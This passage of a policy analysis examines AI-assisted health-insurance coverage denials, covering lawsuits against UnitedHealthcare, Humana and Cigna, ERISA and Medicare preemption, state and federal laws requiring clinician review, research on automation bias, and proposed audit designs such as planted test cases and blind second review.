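The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky agreed with Tunheim about the contract claims but also let the plaintiffs pursue unjust enrichment and fraud. Tunheim had dismissed unjust enrichment because he saw it as a claim for unpaid care. The Kentucky judge treated it as a claim that members had paid premiums for individual review and received something cheaper. In one sentence of the opinion, the judge calls this claim preempted, but the reasoning and the final order let it proceed.

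The plaintiffs conceded that Medicare law preempted their bad-faith claim. The judge supported the fraud claim by citing a 2002 appeals ruling that allowed some tort suits over Medicare benefits. That ruling predates the broader 2003 wording, so the fraud claim looks vulnerable on appeal. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document for the case, Humana preserved its argument that Medicare law bars all the remaining claims.

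| Case | Claims that survived | Claims dismissed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken*, Medicare Advantage | Contract; implied covenant of good faith | Bad faith; negligence based on breach of statute; unjust enrichment; unfair practices; unfair competition | Class-certification motion due December 31, 2026 |
| *Barrows*, Medicare Advantage | Contract; implied covenant of good faith; unjust enrichment; fraud | Bad faith; unfair claims settlement; unfair competition; deceptive practices | In pretrial planning in September 2025; later progress unclear |
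| *Kisting-Leung*, employer plans | Fiduciary duty and California unfair competition, for some plaintiffs | Unpaid benefits, with permission to amend | Class-certification briefing runs into 2027 |

*Lokken* has been the most active case. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that on March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to turn over a wide range of documents about its claims process. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, told both sides to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. UnitedHealth Group's September 2026 *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* lists a representative of Carol Clemens's estate in her place.

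Neither Medicare suit is likely to compensate anyone fully for an injury. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the *Lokken* plaintiffs say that members would have paid less if they had known about nH Predict. Suppose a plan cost $50 a month and a court valued the missing review at a tenth of that. Each member would get back $60 a year, whether or not the insurer had ever denied them coverage. For a million members, that would total $60 million, enough to matter to an insurer, but a patient with a brain injury would also receive only $60. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the standard Medicare one, which could leave even less to refund.

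### One injury under four kinds of plan

Suppose a patient loses coverage for her nursing-home stay because a reviewer signed a denial proposed by software without opening her file. She can't afford the $7,000 that two more weeks would cost, so she goes home. There she falls and suffers a brain injury that costs her $400,000 in care and lost earnings.

| Plan | People, roughly | Malpractice suit against the reviewer | Bad-faith suit against the insurer | Complaint to the licensing board | Claim for the benefit |
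|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual policy | 25 million | **Unsettled:** depends on whether the state recognizes a duty | Open in most states | Open in some states; **unsettled** in others | Open under contract law |
| Insured employer plan | 50 million | Barred by ERISA | Barred by ERISA | Open in Missouri; **unsettled** in many states | Open under ERISA |
| Self-insured employer plan | 100 million | Barred by ERISA | Barred by ERISA | **Unsettled:** probably open | Open under ERISA |
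| Medicare Advantage | 34 million | **Unsettled:** probably barred | **Unsettled:** probably barred | **Unsettled:** probably open | Open through Medicare appeals, then federal court |

The headcounts are rounded figures for about 2025. Roosevelt Forward says two-thirds of covered workers are in self-insured plans and nearly 100 million Americans have ERISA's limited protections. The 50 million figure is half of that number, assuming that the nearly 100 million are the people in self-insured plans and that insured plans cover the remaining third. Both employer rows include some people in government and church plans, who may still have state claims.

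If the patient had an individual policy, she could seek the full $400,000. She would have to prove that the reviewer owed her a duty, that a proper review would have kept her in the nursing home and that staying would have prevented the fall. For a bad-faith claim, she would also usually have to prove that the insurer should have paid, as Schwarcz explains.

With either kind of employer plan, she could prove all of that and still recover nothing for the brain injury. Her benefit claim might also be worthless, because she left before running up the $7,000 bill. The Supreme Court suggested that Davila and Calad could have paid for their care themselves and then sued for reimbursement. A wealthier patient could have stayed and done the same, and would probably not have fallen.

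The contract claims from *Lokken* and *Barrows* might return part of a Medicare Advantage patient's premium. A successful appeal could also cover care she had paid for or still owed for. Clemens owed more than $16,000 when she joined the Minnesota suit, according to *AI-Generated Denials*.

Under all four plans, the patient could still sue her own doctor or the nursing home for discharging her carelessly. Preemption can therefore mean that the only defendants who might have to pay for her injury are the people who wanted to continue her treatment.

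### Ways around the barrier

Only Congress can fully solve the problem for employer plans. To let states allow malpractice suits, it would have to change both the clause that overrides state law and the rule that ERISA's remedies are exclusive. It could instead amend ERISA to allow damages, perhaps only for injuries caused by a denial that nobody had properly examined. A single federal rule would also address insurers' complaint about conflicting state laws. Medicare Advantage would need a separate amendment.

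Congress came close to such a change with the Patients' Bill of Rights. Roosevelt Forward attributes its failure in the late 1990s to fears of frivolous lawsuits and higher premiums, and to President Clinton's impeachment. In 2001 the House and Senate passed different versions but never agreed on one. The Affordable Care Act later left ERISA's limits on damages in place.

The Roosevelt Forward article reports a May 2025 survey of 2,569 adults, only 6% of whom would be content to win just the denied benefit. People earning $50,000 or less were 13 percentage points less likely than wealthier respondents to pursue a case without damages. Answers to a hypothetical question don't show how many injured patients would sue, but lawyers have a reason to turn down cases that cannot cover their own costs.

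Board discipline requires no new federal law, but it would not compensate the patient who fell. FindLaw's article called such discipline "back door" liability, and Missouri's highest court has rejected the argument that ERISA blocks it. Medicare's exception for state licensing laws may also help, although regulators could read it as covering only insurer licensing.

The federal government can also enforce ERISA without waiting for a patient to sue. KFF describes a recent Labor Department case against a large claims administrator accused of automatically denying claims in bulk without deciding whether each patient needed the care. The company settled and set up a fund for members whose claims it had improperly denied. Federal enforcement suits cases that involve many small bills, but the department has to choose which companies to pursue.

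State software laws have a better chance of surviving ERISA preemption if they regulate the product rather than the coverage decision. In 2020, the Supreme Court upheld an Arkansas law regulating what drug-benefit managers pay pharmacies, even though it could raise costs for employer plans. A state could argue that requiring vendors to test their software, as Jennifer Oliva proposes, is similar. But a law dictating how a plan uses the results would affect a central part of the plan's administration, and a right to damages for a wrongful denial could be preempted under the reasoning in *Davila*. The law most likely to survive would let state officials keep untested software off the market but would not let injured patients sue.

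### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

A second federal threat to such laws is President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which encourages the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers "onerous or excessive." The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot preempt these laws by itself. The department would have to persuade a court that an existing federal law or the Constitution overrides them.

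By May 2026, the administration had released a legislative framework recommending that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws, KFF reports. Congress does not appear to have enacted it. Republicans in Congress had earlier failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law.

The framework would preserve general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. Malpractice, bad faith and medical licensing laws also apply whether or not a reviewer uses AI, so a narrowly written federal law might not preempt them. Laws that specifically forbid using AI to deny care would be at greater risk of preemption. The framework also says states should not penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models, which could block suits against vendors when an insurer misuses their software.

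People with individual policies or insured employer plans would lose the most if Congress overrode the human-review laws. State insurance rules already do little for members of self-insured plans, and Medicare Advantage has its own federal requirement that a health professional review medical denials.

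## Whether a required human review is a real check

A law that requires a clinician to review denials protects patients only if that clinician is able and willing to disagree with the software. Cigna's doctors approved the PxDx denials at an average of 1.2 seconds each, so merely requiring a doctor's approval would have changed nothing. Most current rules require more than approval, but few specify how much more. Experiments also suggest that even attentive clinicians miss many of a program's mistakes.

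### The Medicare Advantage rule

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adopted the main federal rule in 2023, effective January 2024. The rule requires insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. The insurer's medical director takes part "where appropriate," according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

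Before an insurer denies care as unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with expertise suited to the service must review the decision. Caroline Fife, a wound-care physician, notes in Intellicure's *Medicare Posts Final Rule for 2024 Policy Changes to Medicare Advantage Plans* that her field has no recognized specialty, so it is unclear whose expertise would qualify. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires the reviewer to have an unrestricted license, but it can be from any state.

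While CMS was writing the rule, several commenters complained that medical directors often made decisions without up-to-date patient data. They wanted CMS to give the directors direct access to all the relevant information and require them to review it. CMS declined, answering that the insurer and the staff who review requests must already look at the patient's history, recommendations and notes, and that medical directors are responsible for the clinical accuracy of the decisions (Federal Register, 2023).

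That answer leaves open who has to read the chart. A nurse could read all of it and a doctor could sign after seeing only the nurse's summary, as Jay Ken Iinuma at first said he did at Aetna. The insurer could argue that its staff had reviewed the record. A patient could reply that the doctor is one of the staff who review requests and so has to read the chart too.

In February 2024, CMS sent insurers further guidance in a memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. National Law Review's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI in Making Coverage Determinations* (2024) reports that software may assist with a decision, but the insurer remains responsible for it. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* quotes the memo as ruling out algorithms that rely on "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical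 history." The law firm Reed Smith adds that a prediction alone cannot justify a decision, and that software must not change an insurer's coverage criteria as it learns.

Under this guidance, an insurer could not end a nursing-home stay just because nH Predict's projected date had arrived, but it could end the stay on that date if a reviewer had considered the patient's notes and agreed. The guidance does not explain how to tell whether a reviewer agreed because of the notes or out of habit.

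Schwarcz calls the federal rule an instructive failure because Cigna's 1.2-second reviews might technically satisfy its ban on using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial. That criticism of the ban is fair, but it is too harsh on the rule as a whole, which also requires insurers to use the clinical notes. A denial based only on mismatched codes ignores those notes. The rule's real weakness is that it lists what an insurer must consider without specifying how carefully the person who signs the denial must consider it.

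CMS enforces the rule through routine contact with insurers, complaint tracking and audits, and it can examine every part of an insurer's decision-making. Its *Audit Protocol and Data Request* for utilization management includes an analysis of insurers' internal criteria. Even when those criteria are sound, an auditor still has to check whether anyone applied them to the patient.

### State laws since 2025

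California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws later that year. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes six more laws that states passed between March and May 2026.

| Law | Takes effect | Who must make or approve a denial | What it requires of the review or the software | Oversight |
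|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A physician or other competent licensed professional | The professional considers the treating clinician's recommendation, the clinical history and the patient's circumstances | State health insurance regulators |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | A physician or other licensed provider | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Insurance commissioner can inspect the software's use at any time |
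| Maryland HB 820 (2025) and HB 1563 (2026) | October 2025 and June 2026 | A health care provider | Software must consider individual circumstances, as in Medicare Advantage | Quarterly reports on denials to the insurance commissioner |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | A person, since software cannot be the sole basis | Insurers disclose their use of AI | Insurance department |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A physician | Independent medical judgment | Insurance department |
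| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | A licensed or qualified health professional | Software must consider the patient's condition and undergo performance reviews | Reports on denials made with the aid of AI |
| Indiana HB 1271 | July 2026 | A health care professional, for reduced payments | The professional reviews the medical record | Insurance department |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 2026 | A person, since software cannot be the sole basis | The decision considers the history and circumstances that the treating clinician presents | Annual certification to the insurance department |
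| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | A health care professional | Independent medical judgment | Disclosure to the insurance department, providers and members |
| Georgia SB 544 | January 2027 | A licensed health care provider | Software may take part in the decision | Insurance department |

Laws that only forbid software from being the sole basis for a denial are the easiest to satisfy without a real review, because a doctor who glances at a proposed denial and clicks "approve" has still contributed to the decision. KFF notes that Illinois, which has a similar ban, also requires a "clinical peer" to make the denial. That improves the reviewer's qualifications but doesn't ensure a careful review.

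Texas's wording is stricter, but an insurer could argue that a program that only proposes a denial has not made any part of the denial. A draft of the bill from the Texas Legislature (2025) would have settled this by forbidding insurers to use software "in any way to suggest" or "recommend" a denial. Under that wording, using PxDx to propose medical denials would have been illegal even if a doctor had then studied every chart.

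Arizona and Utah expressly require independent judgment. AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials* describes Arizona's law as requiring a physician licensed in the state to review each denial personally. That physician may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, so the law covers a nurse's recommendation as well as a program's. Silverboard and colleagues write that Utah's law requires a judgment "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations." In both states, a doctor can still agree with the software every time, and a regulator would have to show that the doctor did not judge independently.

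Indiana's law is more concrete but narrower. It covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. It bars insurers from downcoding a claim solely on the basis of AI unless a health care professional has reviewed the patient's medical record. Few other laws specify so clearly what the human reviewer has to look at. A version that the American College of Surgeons (2026) summarized in February also barred downcoding based only on the diagnosis code.

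According to Schwarcz, no state physician-review law specifies how much time a reviewer must spend or whether a reviewer who disagrees with the software is protected from retaliation, and this appears to be right. California's law specifies what the reviewer must consider, though not whether a summary is enough, so Schwarcz's claim that none of the laws specifies what materials to examine is too strong. Debby Day's four-minute limit at Cigna would not clearly have violated any of these laws.

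Bills in Pennsylvania would come closer to defining a real review. They would require a clinician to review the patient's records, document the assessment and use judgment independent of the AI's recommendation, according to Digitpatrox. One version, Senate Bill 1113, would also let the state temporarily stop an insurer from enrolling new members, which might worry a large insurer more than a fine would.

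Elsewhere, regulators mostly depend on what insurers report. Washington's regulators will learn how many prior authorization requests insurers denied with the aid of AI, and Maryland's can investigate a sudden rise in denials, but neither figure shows what the clinicians did. The Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2026) describes a bill that would have had a licensed professional help evaluate the software during audits, but that would have tested the software rather than the clinician who signs the denial.

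### The Doctors Not AI Act

State insurance laws generally do not apply to self-insured employer plans, but a bill now in Congress would. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced H.R. 10210, the Doctors Not AI Act of 2026, in the House on September 1. It would amend ERISA and the federal health and tax laws that govern private coverage.

A bipartisan bill would allow only a licensed professional "exercising independent clinical judgment" to decide that care is medically unnecessary, according to the Office of Congressman Tom Barrett's *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026). The Office of Congressman Greg Landsman's *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (2026) adds that this person would have to review each patient's individual circumstances. Insurers could still use AI to help process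 claims.

Skeete reports in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* that the bill would also forbid insurers to treat AI output as presumptively valid. If an insurer tells reviewers to accept a projected discharge date unless they can document a reason not to, only disagreeing with the software takes work. Without that presumption, the reviewer would have to justify the denial from the patient's own record. The ban could stop an insurer from making the presumption company policy, though a tired reviewer might still privately assume that the software was right.

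Insurers would also have to put the AI's output in the administrative record, the file behind a decision, and let the patient see it. Judges in ERISA benefit cases usually look only at that record. The patient could then compare the software's proposal with the doctor's stated reasons, and identical wording would be useful evidence. Denial notices would disclose the reviewer's credentials and the software's role.

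The bill went to three House committees, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10210 (119th) Full Analysis*. As of October 8, 2026, Skeete still listed it as introduced.

A separate bill on prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, H.R. 9734, would require physicians to attest that they used independent judgment and that AI did not generate or dictate the denial, according to *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (Office of Congressman Herb Conaway, 2026). LeadingAge's *New Bill Aims to Rein in AI-Driven MA Prior Authorization Denials* adds that federal officials could inspect insurers' algorithms, employee practices and overturn rates.

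A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could sign 50 attestations almost as quickly, but each attestation would be a specific statement about what the doctor had done. If computer logs showed that a statement was false, a licensing board would have clear evidence of dishonest paperwork.

### Why nobody has defined meaningful review

Schwarcz argues that meaningful review is "a quality of cognition, not of procedure." A regulator can require a doctor to open a file or write a paragraph, but can't directly require the doctor to think. The law has to rely on signs that the doctor probably thought, and each of these signs can mislead.

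A minimum review time encourages reviewers to wait out the required minutes. A doctor who must spend four minutes on each case can leave a file on the screen while answering email. A fixed minimum also doesn't account for how much cases differ, since confirming that a policy excludes a service may take 30 seconds, while reviewing a hospital chart may take an hour.

Records of file access have a similar weakness, because a doctor who "click and closes" a file can leave much the same log as one who reads it carefully. The log also can't show whether the doctor noticed the fall recorded on page 212.

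Written reasons for a denial used to be harder to fake in bulk, because a doctor who pasted the same paragraph into hundreds of letters left an obvious pattern. Generative AI can now write a different explanation for each patient and cite the right page of the chart, so a detailed rationale may not show that a doctor read the file.

These signs are much better evidence of a sham review than of a real one. A review time of a second or two strongly suggests rubber-stamping, but 20 minutes only weakly suggests a real review.

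#### The trouble with a 1% override rate

The override rate is the share of the software's proposed denials that reviewers reject. It seems more promising because it measures actual disagreement, but interpreting it requires knowing how often the software is wrong. In the hypothetical examples below, the reviewer rejects 100 of a program's 10,000 proposed denials, an override rate of 1%.

| Program and reviewer | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals the reviewer rejects | Wrong denials that reach patients |
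|---|---|---|---|
| Program wrong 1% of the time, careful reviewer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Program wrong 20% of the time, passive reviewer | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Program wrong 1% of the time, reviewer who rejects at random | 100 | 1 | 99 |

Three very different reviewers would have the same score on a monthly report. The first catches every mistake. The second notices only the most glaring ones, such as a newborn's claim filed under the mother's name, and lets 1,900 other mistakes through. The third reads nothing but rejects one proposal in 100 to look independent.

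Outside evidence about errors can show whether a low override rate reflects an accurate algorithm or a reviewer who rubber-stamps its denials. Suppose an algorithm recommends 10,000 denials and the reviewer overrides 1% of them. An audit then finds that 13% of the remaining 9,900 were wrong, the rate that federal inspectors found in Medicare Advantage for 2019. The reviewer let about 1,290 mistakes stand. Even if all 100 overrides were correct, the reviewer caught only about 7% of the errors.

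An override rate of zero is more revealing, at least for a reviewer with many cases. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. If 99% of the program's proposed denials had been correct, a careful doctor reviewing that many should have found about 1,200 errors. If the doctor found none, either the program was extremely accurate or the review process was very poor.

### Whether clinicians notice a machine's mistakes

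Even a reviewer who wants to be independent can be biased toward the software's recommendation. Schwarcz points to research on anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later estimates toward it, even when people consciously discount it. Status quo bias makes agreement easier, because a reviewer who overrides the software must give reasons and take personal responsibility. Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept the software's recommendation and miss its errors.

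Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

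Doctors who received sound recommendations scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored about 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations and had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case, three times what Cigna's dashboard listed for a prior authorization.

An earlier and larger American experiment had a similar result. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Showing the clinicians an explanation of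 the biased model's predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy. Laws that require insurers to disclose AI output may therefore help patients and judges more than they help reviewers spot errors.

Experience offers some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside a rating they believed came from AI. When that rating was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 20% of the time, compared with 46% for the most experienced. When it was right, both groups were correct about 80% of the time. These results support rules that match a reviewer's expertise to the patient's condition, although even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the supposed AI rating was wrong.

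#### What remains untested on insurance reviewers

No published trial appears to have given insurance reviewers a mix of correct and incorrect proposed denials and counted the mistakes they caught. The clinical experiments could underestimate or overestimate how well these reviewers catch mistakes.

An insurance reviewer sees two conflicting opinions, because the treating clinician has requested care that the software recommends refusing. The doctors in the diagnostic trials had no opposing opinion from a colleague. Reviewers also see the same kinds of requests repeatedly, so they may learn where a program tends to fail.

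But people in experiments know that researchers are studying them, and no one in these experiments risked losing their job for working slowly. Errors are probably also rarer in daily work than in a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong. After 200 correct recommendations in a row, a reviewer might well stop looking for mistakes.

The closest evidence from insurers is UnitedHealthcare's test of a tool that sped up reviews and increased denials. The test does not show whether the reviewers became more accurate or just more willing to deny.

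### Whether human review could make decisions worse

Human review could add mistakes if the software is more accurate than the people checking it. Schwarcz accepts that this may happen in some cases and cites *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

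On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the combination 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%.

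In the experiments, people helped when they were better at the task than the AI and hurt when they were worse. Nobody has published a comparison of human reviewers and AI on coverage denials. A program that checks whether a request meets a written rule may already be more reliable than a hurried doctor. But one that predicts when a patient can go home may lack information a doctor could get with a phone call, such as that nobody there can help the patient up the stairs. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so human changes would probably reduce accuracy on more tasks today.

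But when reviewers see only proposed denials, their mistakes can reduce accuracy without adding to the number of wrongful denials, because a reviewer who rejects a proposed denial approves the care.

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 denials, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer overturns 30 of the wrong denials but also mistakenly approves 38 of the 950 requests that the insurer should have denied. The review makes the process less accurate, raising total errors from 50 to 58, but it cuts wrongful denials from 50 to 20. That would be a good trade if the requests were for scans or a few more days in a nursing home, but it might be a bad one for risky spinal operations.

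### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows the rules. Green examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some forbade decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from its advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. The state laws on coverage denials use all three approaches.

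Green's first objection is that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they override it in the wrong cases. His second objection is that the policies make a faulty algorithm look safe. A legislature that would never let software cut off nursing-home care by itself may accept the same software if a doctor has to sign off. If the doctor catches few errors, patients are little better off, and the company can blame the doctor for the errors that remain.

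The objection that human review is not a real check is strongest when the reviewer is the only safeguard, but it is a weaker argument for dropping the requirement. Even a reviewer who misses most errors will spare some patients a wrongful denial, and a lawyer can question that reviewer under oath. The plaintiffs suing Cigna and UnitedHealth also rely on the companies' statements that clinicians make the decisions. Such suits would be much harder to bring if insurers could openly let software deny care.

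Green would require a government agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that its proposed form of human oversight works. An insurer could test its own human review by adding cases with known mistakes to a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. The state laws passed so far do not appear to require such a test.

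## Ways to design review so that it does not become a formality

A doctor is more likely to rubber-stamp a denial when software has already flagged the request, summarized the chart and drafted the reasons. An insurer can change those conditions before courts decide who is liable, and legislators have proposed requiring some of the changes. The evidence for most of these changes is indirect, and insurers or reviewers can find a way to evade each one.

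### Software that may approve but not deny

Many insurers already limit their software to approving requests or passing them to a person. Routine requests get a fast answer, and doctors have more time for the doubtful ones. If the software wrongly approves a request, the insurer loses money but the patient still gets care. Mello and colleagues favor this use of AI because insurers approve most prior authorization requests anyway.

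But an insurer can use approve-only software to increase denials, as ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found when they investigated EviCore in 2024. EviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews requests for insurers covering about 100 million people. Its algorithm can approve a request or send it to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees said the company could adjust how many requests the algorithm sent for review, a control some insiders called "the dial."

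EviCore's algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval. Suppose staff review only requests that score below 75%, and the company then raises the threshold to 95%. If 300 of every 1,000 requests fall between the two thresholds, with an average score of 85%, the doctors will deny about 45 more requests per 1,000, even though the software itself denies none.

Some of those 45 denials may be correct, since a person can notice problems that the algorithm missed. But former employees said EviCore adjusted the threshold for manual review when the company wasn't saving clients enough to justify its contracts, and reversed the change when doctors or employers complained. Cigna said EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care." Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said changing the amount of manual review did not appear to violate any standard.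 A state could require insurers to report the threshold, each change to it and the medical reason.

A badly worded law can also prevent software from approving requests on its own. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Ensure Human Oversight in Medical Insurance Payment Decisions* (2025), known as LD 955, barred insurers from basing an "approval, denial or adjustment" of coverage solely on AI. In *Testimony of Joanne Rawlings-Sekunda* (2025), the state's insurance bureau objected that a second approval seemed unnecessary and could delay treatment.

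### Keeping the software's answer from the reviewer

Even if software can only approve requests, a reviewer can still read an AI-written summary and see a recommendation to deny. Mello and colleagues propose that a medical professional judge complex requests without either, and that insurers be required to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. Reviewers couldn't defer to a recommendation they hadn't seen, which would address the automation bias that clinicians have shown in experiments.

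The proposal would add time to reviews, as Mello and colleagues acknowledge. In a UnitedHealthcare test, a tool that points clinicians to the main evidence in a file cut six to ten minutes from each review. If going without such help added eight minutes to each of 10,000 complex requests, the extra work would take about 1,333 hours and cost about $200,000 at $150 an hour. Insurers also have less time to decide. According to Undark (2026), the seven-day limit on standard requests took effect for most public plans in January 2026. A doctor who has to skim a 300-page chart to meet the deadline may miss a record of a fall that a good AI search would have found.

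An insurer could evade the rule by classifying few requests as complex. It could also have nurses write the summaries, which would recreate the process Jay Ken Iinuma first described at Aetna. A record of what appeared on the reviewer's screen would be more useful than a company-wide attestation, which would not show what a doctor saw before signing a particular denial.

A compromise would let reviewers see the software's answer only after they have made a first decision. This idea comes from research on decision aids outside insurance. The reviewer would read the request, the patient's record and the coverage criteria, then enter a decision and a short reason. The system would save both before showing the software's answer. The reviewer could still change the decision but would have to explain why.

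Suppose a doctor reviewing 100 requests approves 12 before seeing the software's answers, then changes 11 of those to denials after seeing them. The software's answers may have revealed something the doctor missed. But an auditor checking whether the doctor was deferring to the software could start with those 11 files instead of reading all 100.

Reviewers can often guess the answer. If they receive only requests that the software would not approve, a hurried doctor could enter "deny" every time. The insurer could make guessing harder by mixing in copies of requests it had already approved, which would not delay any patient's care. If 20 of 100 files were such copies and the reviewer denied all 100, the insurer would know something was wrong.

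### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Airport security agencies test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and recording whether they report the weapons. An insurer could similarly add files with known mistakes to a reviewer's queue, each with a proposed denial that looks like any other.

Two state bills, the New York State Senate's *S. 10241* and the Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms, and Other Automated Technologies* (2025), would require insurers to test their coverage algorithms at least twice a year. Neither would require testing the people who check the algorithms' output. The Arkansas bill would add training for clinicians to assess AI output critically, but this may not be enough, since faulty recommendations misled even the doctors with AI training in the Pakistani trial.

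The best planted cases would probably be old denials that an independent reviewer overturned, with the names and dates changed. The insurer would not have to invent mistakes, and someone outside the company would already have decided the right answer.

If an insurer adds 20 wrongful denials to 1,000 real proposed denials and the reviewer catches 18 of the 20, the reviewer is almost certainly not rubber-stamping, unless they could recognize the planted files. A reviewer who read nothing and rejected 1% of proposals at random would have an 82% chance of catching none of the planted denials. A reviewer who flipped a coin for every file would catch 18 or more only about once in 5,000 tests.

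The reviewer caught 90% of the planted mistakes, but 20 cases are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. The last column of the table below gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates that are reasonably consistent with each result.

| Planted mistakes | Caught | Catch rate in the test | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
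| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

The uncertainty makes a large difference to patients. If 50 of the 1,000 real proposals were wrong, a reviewer who caught 90% of mistakes would let five wrongful denials through. At the ends of the interval in the first row, the number would be about 16 or fewer than one. An insurer could get a more precise estimate by combining five such tests, but would then take longer to identify a careless reviewer.

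A doctor who overturned every denial would catch all 20 mistakes, so the insurer should also plant some correct denials and count how many the doctor overturns.

Planting 20 cases with deliberate mistakes among 1,000 real ones would add little to the cost of review. At eight minutes each, the planted cases would take less than three hours, or about $400 of a doctor's time, compared with $20,000 for the real ones. They may also help reviewers stay alert, because someone who expects a mistake every 50 files or so has more reason to keep looking than someone who hasn't seen one in weeks.

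An insurer could test its reviewers by planting files with known mistakes and scoring how many they catch. But an insurer that wanted good scores could plant only obvious mistakes or tell its reviewers when to expect a test. Reviewers might also spot a planted file by its odd dates. A regulator could make cheating harder by choosing the files and deciding when to insert them, though the scores would still apply only to the kinds of mistakes in the test.

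### A second review of a random sample

A second doctor can review a random sample of the insurer's real decisions to find mistakes. This doctor receives the request and the patient's record but is not told what the first reviewer or the software decided. Breast-screening programs in several European countries use a similar safeguard, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The federal inspectors who checked Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 also used a sample, though their review was not necessarily blind.

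Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials and has second doctors review 200 of them, chosen at random. If those doctors would have approved 26, or 13%, the rate for all 10,000 is probably between 9% and 18%. The insurer could immediately reverse any of the 26 denials that proved wrong, including those of patients who would never have appealed.

Two careful doctors can disagree. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization for Little John Cupp, an Ohio maintenance worker whose heart was pumping poorly, but approved a cheaper stress test. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Of four cardiology experts ProPublica asked about the case, three considered the catheterization appropriate and one would have chosen the stress test. A second reviewer could have reached either answer, so an insurer should send disagreements to a third doctor before counting them as errors.

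The Arkansas bill, as filed, would have required every denial, rather than only a sample, to be reviewed by a clinician who had not made the original denial and did not work for a review company. That would protect more patients than checking one denial in 50, but it would cost far more.

Insurers could weaken a second review by giving it to a colleague with the same quota, or by leaving the first decision visible in the file. State regulators can reduce this risk by drawing the sample themselves, but the penalties they impose matter too. Connecticut's insurance department examined 196 EviCore files, found more than 77 violations and fined the company $16,000, about $200 per violation. The violations were not necessarily wrongful denials, but a penalty that small would give a large company little reason to change.

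### Caseload limits and logs

Tests of reviewers' attention won't help much if reviewers don't have time to read the cases. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies who joined EviCore in 2018, told ProPublica that her supervisor set a minimum of 15 decisions an hour, which left her no more than four minutes for each case. Debby Day described the same pace at Cigna.

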